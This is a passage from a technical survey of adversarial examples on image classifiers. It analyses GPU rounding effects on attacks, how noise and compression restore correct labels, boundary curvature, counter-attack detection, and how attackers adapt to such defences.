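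Over 1,000 identical runs, the score varied by about ±0.9 × 10⁻⁹. Across simulated orders of addition, it varied by about ±3 × 10⁻⁹, so the real runs covered only part of the possible range. As the classifier was moved away from the boundary in steps of 10⁻¹², labels stopped changing between real runs after 700 steps and between simulated orders after 2,400. The order of addition did not change the label of a point farther from the boundary than that.

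These absolute figures shouldn't be carried over to other classifiers. If the inputs had a typical size of 1, rounding in 64-bit arithmetic could change this sum by at most about 2 × 10⁻¹³, so the inputs must have been much larger or part of the calculation less precise. Shanmugavelu and colleagues say only that they drew the inputs from a normal distribution centred at the origin.

They also showed that the order of addition changes from run to run on a GPU. On a GH200, they recorded the order in which blocks of threads updated a common total. The rank correlation between repeated runs, which is 1 for identical orders, was between 0.31 and 0.70. Running a large matrix multiplication on the same GPU at the same time changed the orders further. By choosing the size of that matrix, they could push the linear classifier's output for points near the boundary towards the label they wanted at least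 82.7% of the time.

The headline result, that standard tests may overestimate robustness by up to 4.6%, comes from graph neural networks, not image classifiers. A graph neural network classifies connected items, such as papers linked by citations, by repeatedly adding up information from each item's neighbours. The standard software does this with atomic operations, so these networks are unusually exposed to changes in the order of addition.

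The 4.6% also requires the extra workload. In the case Shanmugavelu and colleagues cite, an attack left an average of 316 of 500 items correctly classified, and a workload tuned to cause errors reduced this to 303, a drop of 2.6 percentage points, or 4.1% of 316. The table's numbers therefore don't quite match the published figure.

Without the workload, the average number of correct items was the same with deterministic and nondeterministic software in all 21 comparisons, even though an item counted as misclassified if just one of 10,000 repeated classifications was wrong. Ordinary variation in the order of addition very rarely changed individual labels.

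These experiments repeat only the classification of finished inputs, not the attack, so they can't show whether small differences grow from one attack step to the next.

### How a sign step could amplify the difference

The sign function can turn a tiny difference between gradients into a much larger difference between images. Suppose one pixel's gradient is 2 × 10⁻⁹ in one run and −1 × 10⁻⁹ in an otherwise identical run, because the GPU added the terms in a different order. With a step size of α = 2/255, the first run raises the pixel by 2/255 and the second lowers it by 2/255, so the two images now differ by 4/255 at that pixel. An attack that used the raw gradient would have moved the pixel by almost the same amount in both runs.

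A rough calculation shows how often this might happen. Suppose the gradient's components follow a bell curve around zero, and the differences between two runs follow a much narrower one. Let r be the standard deviation of the differences divided by that of the components. The share of components whose sign differs between the runs is then about r/π. The table gives the expected number of differing signs in a single step, counting each colour value separately.

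| r | CIFAR-10 image (3,072 values) | ImageNet image, 224 × 224 (150,528 values) |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.1 | 5 |
| 10⁻³ | 1 | 48 |

A ratio of 10⁻⁶ is plausible for well-behaved 32-bit calculations. In a 100-step attack, most CIFAR-10 images would then have no differences in sign between the two runs, while a typical ImageNet image would have a few. In 16-bit arithmetic, which keeps only about three digits, differences could appear from the first step. These examples are illustrative, since the real ratio depends on the network.

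One changed sign has almost no direct effect on the loss, because that pixel's gradient is close to zero. It matters only through later steps, where the changed pixel alters the other pixels' gradients by much more than rounding does. More signs can then change, and the two runs can diverge. On a smooth loss they'll probably still end at similar losses, as runs from different random starts did in the experiments of Mądry and colleagues. The label is most likely to differ if the image ends close to the decision boundary or the loss is rough.

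A new random start changes nearly every pixel at once, whereas a change in the order of addition initially changes a few pixels at most. Reordering is therefore unlikely to change the outcome for more images than a new start does.

### No measurement on image classifiers

No one appears to have published an experiment that repeats an identical PGD attack on an image classifier and measures how far the runs diverge, so the amplification is a plausible mechanism, but its size is unknown.

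Users have reported this problem. According to the torchattacks instructions, users who want the same adversarial examples from the same seed should turn on a deterministic setting. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Nondeterminism even when setting all seeds, 0 workers, and cudnn.deterministic*, someone computing image gradients for adversarial attacks still got varying results with that setting on. It is unclear from the post how large the differences were or whether any attack's outcome changed.

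*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) comes closest to testing whether rounding errors affect an attack's outcome. It repeated three PGD experiments with and without a software patch that makes GPU operations deterministic, and the results were consistent. But each attack had only five steps, which leaves little time for differences to grow.

Ordinary classification also seems stable. *Characterizing and Taming Model Instability Across Edge Devices* (2020) ran the same image network on five phone models and found very little disagreement. With PNG files, which store pixels exactly, there was none, so the chips' arithmetic didn't change any labels. Rounding is more likely to change the labels of attacked images, because many lie close to the decision boundary. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) notes that a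 numerical difference is harmless when the margin is large and becomes visible only when it changes the leading class.

The missing experiment is simply to run PGD twice from the same starting image with deterministic settings off, then count the pixels that differ after each step and the labels that differ at the end. Two runs with the settings on should agree exactly, and two runs from different random starts would show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

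There is better evidence that small numerical differences grow during training, which takes far more steps than an attack. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, compared 50 training runs of a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with the same seed to 50 with different seeds. The standard deviation of the test accuracy with the same seed was 74% as large as with different seeds, and the variance about 55% as large. Someone who retrains a classifier before attacking it may therefore be attacking different weights even if every seed matches.

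## Finished adversarial images under noise and under a second attack

Rounding alters an attack while it runs. Printing, compression, added noise or a second attack can disturb the finished image far more, after which the network often returns to the correct label. How often this happens depends strongly on how far past the decision boundary the first attack left the image.

### Printed and photographed images

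Kurakin and colleagues measured the destruction rate, the share of successful adversarial images that the network labels correctly again after a transformation. An image that changes from one wrong label to another counts as having survived.

They printed clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages with a handheld phone under ordinary indoor light, and cropped the photos with software. Each test started with 102 images. One series used random images, and the other used images that the network labelled correctly when clean and wrongly after the attack, with at least 80% confidence. The table gives the destruction rates, with ε on the 0–255 scale.

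| Attack | Random images, ε = 2 | Random images, ε = 16 | Selected images, ε = 2 | Selected images, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 61.1% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 5.1% |
| I-FGSM | 71.7% | 40.4% | 80.8% | 60.0% |
| I-FGSM aimed at the least likely class | 82.1% | 72.2% | 93.1% | 87.5% |

The least-likely-class attack was the most effective on digital files but the least effective on photographs of them. At ε = 16, it lowered accuracy on randomly chosen images to 1.0%, but photographing those images raised accuracy to 60.0%. For FGSM, accuracy was 36.3% before photographing and 36.4% after.

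Kurakin and colleagues were surprised that images from iterated attacks were more fragile when selected for fooling the network with high confidence. They suggest that iterated attacks reach high confidence through "subtle co-adaptations" between pixel values, and that a camera doesn't preserve these co-adaptations. Their explanation resembles the overfitting explanation for poor transfer between networks.

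Two other things may widen the gap between FGSM and the iterated attacks. FGSM usually changes the image more in total, so more of the change can remain after the image is photographed. The selected images also differ between attacks. At ε = 16, photographs of the clean versions were still classified correctly 93.3% of the time in the I-FGSM test but only 81.8% in the FGSM test, so FGSM's selected images were harder to recognize even without an attack. Selection can't explain the gap on random images, where the difference of 28 points is more than three standard errors even though each rate is based on only about 50 fooled images.

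Kurakin and colleagues also applied simpler changes to 1,000 images attacked at ε = 16. Changing the brightness or contrast destroyed less than 5% of FGSM and I-FGSM images, and less than 20% of the least-likely-class ones. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80–90% for the iterated attacks. None of these changes destroyed every adversarial image.

### Attacks that stop just past the boundary

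Dziedzic and Krishnan tested the most fragile kind of adversarial image. They ran 40 iterations of PGD and 100 of the C&W attack, both tuned to change the image as little as possible. The attacks reduced accuracy to 0%. They then added Gaussian or uniform noise to the finished images, or compressed them in one of three ways: dropping high frequencies, storing fewer colour levels, or keeping only the largest components of a matrix decomposition (SVD).

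Accuracy recovered to about 85% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on ImageNet, compared with 93.56% and 76.13% without any attack. If the images the networks originally misclassified stayed misclassified, the disturbance undid roughly nine in ten successful attacks on both datasets.

How well a disturbance worked depended on its size, measured as the distance between the image before and after, and hardly at all on its type. All the methods worked best at a similar size. A disturbance that is too small leaves the wrong label in place, and one that is too large destroys the picture. On clean CIFAR-10 images, uniform noise of up to 0.03 per pixel value (on the 0–1 scale) left accuracy at 92.59%, and noise of up to 0.1 lowered it to 70.67%.

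Voting over many noisy copies of each image recovers slightly more accuracy. With uniform noise and 128 copies, accuracy was within 3% of the network's accuracy on clean images, though 16 copies gave most of the benefit.

Compressing an image to repair it can cause new errors. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, tested an Inception v3 trained with Gaussian noise. It correctly labelled 57% of very noisy ImageNet pictures, but only 10% of the same pictures after JPEG compression, although a person can barely see the difference.

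### The Taylor expansion

Why should noise change the label of an adversarial image so much more easily than that of a clean one? Dziedzic and Krishnan start from the Taylor expansion of f(x), the network's confidence in one class for image x. With η for the added noise, g for the gradient of f and H for its Hessian (the table of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the image moves),

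f(x + η) ≈ f(x) + ηᵀg + ½ηᵀHη

Write M₁ for the length of g and M₂ for the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature of f in the direction where it curves upwards most. The terms after f(x) then add up to at most

‖η‖ · M₁ + ½‖η‖² · M₂

When M₁ and M₂ are large, a small disturbance could change the confidence a lot. Dziedzic and Krishnan computed the largest eigenvalues for 1,024 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 and found that they were on average about ten times higher at the adversarial images than at the originals. The original class had the smallest gradient of the ten classes on 99% of clean images, while the adversarial class had the smallest gradient on only 1% of the C&W images.

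Dziedzic and Krishnan read this as the mathematical reason why noise restores labels. The measurement fits that reading, but two things weaken it.

The bound describes the worst direction, and random noise almost never points that way. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ for each of the n pixel values, the first-order term has a standard deviation of σM₁, and the second-order term averages ½σ² times the sum of all the eigenvalues. On CIFAR-10, where n = 3,072, noise with σ = 0.03 has a length of about 1.66. The bound therefore allows a first-order change of 1.66M₁, which is 55 times the typical change of 0.03M₁. If H had one large eigenvalue and the rest were zero, the bound would overstate the average second-order change by a factor of 3,072. The largest eigenvalue is therefore a poor predictor of the effect of random noise unless many other eigenvalues are also large.

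The softmax function alone could also produce a tenfold difference. In a linear classifier with two classes, if p is the probability of the correct class and v is the gradient of the margin, the Hessian of the cross-entropy loss has one nonzero eigenvalue, p(1 − p)‖v‖². This is 0.0099‖v‖² for a clean image with p = 0.99 and 0.25‖v‖², about 25 times as large, for an image on the boundary, where p = 0.5. The same factor p(1 − p) appears in the derivatives of the confidence. The boundary of this classifier is flat, so high eigenvalues may mean only that the attack stopped close to the boundary.

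### A flat boundary restores at most half

The recovery rates give better evidence about the shape of the boundary than the eigenvalues do. Suppose an adversarial image lies a distance d beyond a flat boundary, and someone adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Only the part of the noise that points straight across the boundary matters, and it also has standard deviation σ. The correct label comes back with probability

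Φ(−d/σ)

where Φ is the normal distribution function from the section on random classifiers. For d = 2σ this is 2.3%, for d = σ it is 16%, and for an image exactly on the boundary it is 50%. More noise brings the probability closer to 50% but never above it.

The same limit holds for any linear classifier, with two or more classes, and for any noise, Gaussian or not, that produces each pattern η as often as its opposite, −η. In a linear classifier, the images with a given label form a convex region, meaning that the straight line between any two of them stays inside the region. If x + η and x − η both had the correct label, then x, which lies halfway between them, would have it too. But x is adversarial and has the wrong label, so at most one of the two can be correct, and the noise restores the correct label at most half the time.

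Dziedzic and Krishnan restored the correct label for about nine in ten adversarial images by adding noise, apparently with one draw per image, since they report voting over several draws separately. The region of correct labels around these images therefore can't have been convex. The boundary must have curved around the adversarial region, so that moving in most directions from an adversarial image led back to the correct class.

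It doesn't take much curvature. Let the adversarial image lie a distance d past the boundary, and let the boundary fall away from the clean side by κs²/2 at a sideways distance s, where κ is the curvature. Gaussian noise moves the image sideways by about σ√(n − 1), so the label comes back with probability

Φ(κσ(n − 1)/2 − d/σ)

For noise of standard deviation σ = 0.03 in each of n = 3,072 dimensions, an image at distance d = 0.01 from a boundary with curvature κ = 0.03 has an 85% probability of crossing it, compared with 37% if the boundary were flat. A curvature of 0.03 corresponds to a circle with a radius of about 33, or 20 times the length of the noise. Over that length the boundary falls away by 0.04, which would look flat in a two-dimensional plot. But the noise moves the image sideways in 3,071 directions at once, and the small effects of the curvature in each direction add up.

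This argument applies only to symmetric noise. Compression isn't random and could move every adversarial image back towards its clean original. It could then restore more than half of them even if the boundary is flat.

### Why clean images withstand the same noise

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, explain why the noise that undoes an attack leaves clean images alone. Suppose a clean image lies a distance D from a flat boundary, and the noise moves it to a random point within a distance δ, where δ is larger than D. They prove that the label changes with a probability of at most

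½ · (1 − D²/δ²)^(n/2)

For n = 3,072 and noise ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, the chance that the noise carries an image across is about one in ten million, because nearly all of a random move runs along the boundary. An adversarial image is so close to the boundary that the small part of the noise pointing across it can be enough to cross it. Sutton and colleagues show that if the typical distance to the boundary shrinks towards zero as n grows, random noise keeps causing errors however large n is.

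They also tested this on real networks. For each image on which an attack could fool the network, they drew 2,000 random disturbances and counted the image as unstable if any of them changed its label. On two-class problems made from CIFAR-10, the median share of unstable test images was 0.17% with noise up to twice as long as the attack's change, 2.57% with noise up to five times as long, and 40.57% with noise up to ten times as long. On ImageNet, with noise up to ten times as long, the share was 2.5% for a ResNet-50 and 1.4% for VGG19.

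The bound would allow about 0.02% for CIFAR-10 images at ten times the length, even after 2,000 draws. The 40.57% result may exceed this only because the attack overestimated the distance D. Sutton and colleagues searched for the shortest successful change along a single gradient-based direction, and the nearest error may lie in another. If the attack overestimated the distance by 60%, a flat boundary would give roughly 41%.

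Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, had already derived the general rule. For an image with n input values, changing the label by moving in a random direction takes about √n times the distance to the nearest point on the boundary, or 55 times for a CIFAR-10 image. They measure curvature by the largest ball that fits against the boundary from either side. For an image 0.2 from the boundary, their proof requires that ball to have a radius of at least 3,000. They report that real networks follow the rule closely anyway.

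Ford and colleagues turn the relation around and use the errors in noise to predict the distance to the nearest adversarial example. If a fraction μ of noisy copies of a clean image get a wrong label, a flat boundary lies at a distance of

−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ)

With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the nearest error is predicted to be 0.23 away, while the noisy copies are about 5.54 away. Ford and colleagues compared such predictions with the distances to the nearest errors that PGD could find on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, and the two were close for most images. They conclude that adversarial examples are about as near as we should expect if a network still makes mistakes in noise.

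### A dent in a flat boundary

So the boundary looks flat from the clean image and curved from the adversarial one. Both can be true if the boundary is mostly flat but has narrow dents that reach towards the clean image. An attack tuned for the smallest change would end at the tip of one.

Suppose the main boundary is 0.25 from a clean image, and a dent in it brings a wrong label as close as 0.20. The attack stops at the tip of the dent, 0.05 short of the main boundary. Noise with σ = 0.05 then moves the image about 2.8 sideways and out of the dent. The noise in the direction of the main boundary also has a standard deviation of 0.05, so the correct label returns with probability Φ(0.05/0.05), or 84%.

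Ford and colleagues' test would barely detect the dent. Noise around the clean image would reach an error rate of 1% at σ = 0.107, from which the flat model would predict an error at a distance of 0.25, and PGD would find one at 0.20. The gaps between prediction and attack are larger in their own examples. For one CIFAR-10 image, the flat model predicted an error at 0.081 and the attack found one at 0.159. For an ImageNet picture of a panda, it predicted an error at 0.246, while a targeted attack found one at 0.189 and an untargeted attack found one with a different label at 0.024.

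The dent is a guess that fits the numbers. Ford and colleagues plotted slices of image space centred on clean images, but plotting slices centred on adversarial images, in many random directions, would test the guess.

After noise restores an adversarial image's correct label, the image can still be close to one the network mislabels. Ford and colleagues show this with the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which holds for every possible boundary. If a fraction μ of noisy copies have a wrong label, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an image the network mislabels. For example, if noise with σ = 0.03 restores the correct label nine times out of ten, that distance is about 0.04. An attacker who could see the noise would need to change such a copy very little to fool the network again.

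### Attacking the adversarial image again

A second attack needs a much smaller change than random noise to push an adversarial image across the nearest decision boundary, because it moves the image directly toward the boundary, while most of the noise runs parallel to it. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack*, detect adversarial images by measuring how far the second attack moves them. They credit the idea to Worzyk and Kramer (2018) and add a proof for the C&W attack.

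In the version they analyse, the attack lowers

D² + a · max(m, 0)

where D is the distance from the clean image, m is the margin and a is a constant. While the label is correct, m is positive and the second term pushes the image towards the boundary. Once the label is wrong, that term vanishes and only D² remains, so the attack turns back towards the clean image. A successful attack therefore settles on the boundary itself. Run the same attack again from there, now with the wrong label as the one to change, and it has almost no distance to cover.

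Write r for the distance between the finished image and the point on the boundary where the attack would settle if it ran forever. The proof assumes that:

- the network consists of linear pieces, as networks with the common ReLU activation do;
- the attack's steps shrink towards zero, but slowly enough that their sum is infinite;
- everything within 3r of the settling point belongs to linear pieces that touch that point;
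- the margin has a nonzero gradient inside each piece, and no edge between pieces runs along the decision boundary;
- the counter attack takes small enough steps, uses a large enough a and stops as soon as the label changes.

Under these conditions the counter attack stays within 3r of the settling point, so it moves the image by at most 4r. As the original attack runs longer, r shrinks to zero. Clean images do not get closer to the boundary, so in the limit the distance the counter attack moves an image perfectly separates adversarial images from clean ones.

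Rottmann and colleagues could check the assumptions only on a two-dimensional toy problem, using a network with eight hidden neurons. In that test, detection became perfect as the original attack ran longer. They then ran the attack on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet at its default settings, with 1,000 iterations. In the table, AUROC is the probability that the counter attack moves a random adversarial image less far than a random clean one. The return rate is the share of adversarial images that went back to their original label. Each row uses the same distance measure for both attacks.

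| What both attacks minimized | CIFAR-10 AUROC | CIFAR-10 return rate | ImageNet AUROC | ImageNet return rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of changed pixels | 91.86% | 99.88% | 98.73% | 100% |
| Overall length of the change | 99.13% | 99.94% | 96.04% | 97.20% |
| Largest change to any pixel | 96.29% | 99.5% | 95.61% | 97.6% |

Combining different measures also worked, and the best combination reached 99.73% on ImageNet.

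These figures are high, but a detector also needs a threshold. At the most accurate threshold for the overall-length attack on CIFAR-10, the detector missed 197 of 5,000 adversarial images and flagged 191 of 5,000 clean ones. (An appendix gives much lower error counts in its text, but they don't match its table.) If one image in a thousand were adversarial, only about one flagged image in 40 would be a real attack at this false alarm rate of 3.8%.

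Because the counter attack usually returns an attacked image to its original class, it could also be used to repair images. It would have to run only on images the detector flags, because on a clean image it would replace a correct label with a wrong one. With the threshold above, it would repair about 96% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and mislabel 3.8% of the clean ones. It works less well against targeted attacks, which push an image towards a chosen class. For these, the return rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 99.94% to 73.32%, although the images were easier to detect. A likely reason is that an image pushed towards a chosen class can end up closer to some third class than to its original one.

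These results all concern C&W attacks. Rottmann and colleagues did not test I-FGSM or PGD, and they warn that their argument need not hold for attacks that don't minimize the change. The three-pixel linear classifier from the first section shows why. Its clean image has a score of 0.3 and lies 0.131 from the boundary. With a budget of 0.1, I-FGSM ends at a score of −0.05, only 0.022 past the boundary, so the counter attack would expose the image. With a budget of 0.2, the score would be −0.4 and the image would be 0.175 past the boundary. It would then be further from the boundary than the clean image was, so the distances would wrongly suggest that the clean image was the adversarial one.

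### What the attacker can do about it

An attacker can prevent noise from restoring the correct label by pushing the image deeper into the wrong class's region. Dziedzic and Krishnan illustrate this with an ImageNet picture and Gaussian noise, classifying 100 noisy copies at each noise level. As the noise grows, the label changes from the adversarial class to the correct class and then to an unrelated one. They call the range of noise levels that restores the correct class the recovery window. The window is wide for an adversarial image very close to the original (at a distance of 0.006). It narrows as the attack gets stronger, until no noise level restores the correct label, even though the change to the picture is still invisible. They found a similar window on heart recordings, where noise restored the correct label only if the noise vector's length was between 0.7 and 1.6.

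To make an adversarial image survive random noise, an attacker has to move it past the decision boundary by a distance much smaller than the length of the noise. With noise of σ = 0.03 on CIFAR-10, the wrong label survives 95% of the time if the image lies 1.645σ, or about 0.05, past a flat boundary. For the curved boundary in the earlier example, the distance is 0.09. The defender's noise has a length of 1.66. The attacker needs so much less because all of the extra distance is in one direction, while the noise is spread over thousands of directions.

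Ordinary PGD's budget is often large enough for this. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 allows a change of length up to 1.74, many times the distances of around 0.2 in these examples. So the recovery of nine in ten images doesn't carry over to a PGD attack that uses its whole budget.

The attacker doesn't need to know which disturbance the defender will use. Dziedzic and Krishnan designed C&W attacks against one defence and tested the images on six defences. They deliberately kept the adaptation weak, limiting it to a single step. The table shows the remaining accuracy (%) on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10 and 3,000 from ImageNet.

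| Dataset, and the defence the attacker planned for | Frequency compression | Fewer colour levels | SVD compression | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise | Laplace noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, frequency compression | 0.20 | 80.75 | 83.05 | 81.15 | 79.65 | 78.70 |
| CIFAR-10, Gaussian noise | 4.45 | 48.70 | 44.80 | 51.50 | 61.75 | 60.15 |
| CIFAR-10, Laplace noise | 3.05 | 23.35 | 24.60 | 23.80 | 39.15 | 46.70 |
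| ImageNet, frequency compression | 0.10 | 75.50 | 75.83 | 77.04 | 77.49 | 76.29 |
| ImageNet, Gaussian noise | 0.57 | 26.67 | 6.67 | 58.68 | 58.62 | 64.95 |
| ImageNet, Laplace noise | 0.33 | 18.59 | 4.16 | 29.76 | 29.84 | 50.00 |

An attacker who plans for frequency compression breaks that defence completely but hardly affects the others. Planning for Laplace noise, which has occasional large values, does the most damage overall, because an attacker prepared for a harsh disturbance is also prepared for milder ones. On CIFAR-10, this attack reduces accuracy to 46.70% when the defence is Laplace noise, and to about 24% when it is Gaussian noise or fewer colour levels.

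The paper's summary of the CIFAR-10 results overstates the attack's effect. It gives about 23.8% as the highest accuracy left on the randomized defences, but the paper's table shows 39.15% for uniform noise and 46.70% for Laplace noise. One step of planning removes much but not nearly all of the protection. With more steps, the attack could reduce accuracy to 0% against a defence that votes over many noisy copies, as the section on random classifiers described.

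The table doesn't give the distance between the attacked images and the originals, so it isn't clear how much of the damage comes from planning for noise and how much from larger changes to the images. An attack planned to survive strong noise will probably end up further from the original. Dziedzic and Krishnan similarly suggest that images planned against uniform noise transferred better than those planned against Gaussian noise because the uniform noise was stronger. Comparing the attacks at equal distances from the originals would separate the two effects.

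Designing the attack with the defence in mind also works against the diffusion purifiers from the section on random classifiers. Du and colleagues did this with their exact-gradient attack.

Moving an image further past the decision boundary should also help against the counter attack, which moves the image a short distance only if the original attack stopped at the boundary. The C&W attack controls this with a setting for the minimum margin by which the wrong class must win. Rottmann and colleagues kept it at zero, as their proof requires, and left other values to later work. They expect the counter attack would still distinguish attacked images from clean ones, but they don't claim it is impossible to evade.

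The budget limits how far past the decision boundary an attacker can push an image. In the three-pixel example with ε = 0.1, the lowest possible score is −0.05, and even at that score, noise with σ = 0.05 restores the correct label 33% of the time. For some images on a network trained to resist attacks, the only adversarial examples within the budget may likewise lie just past the boundary, where a little noise can restore the correct label.
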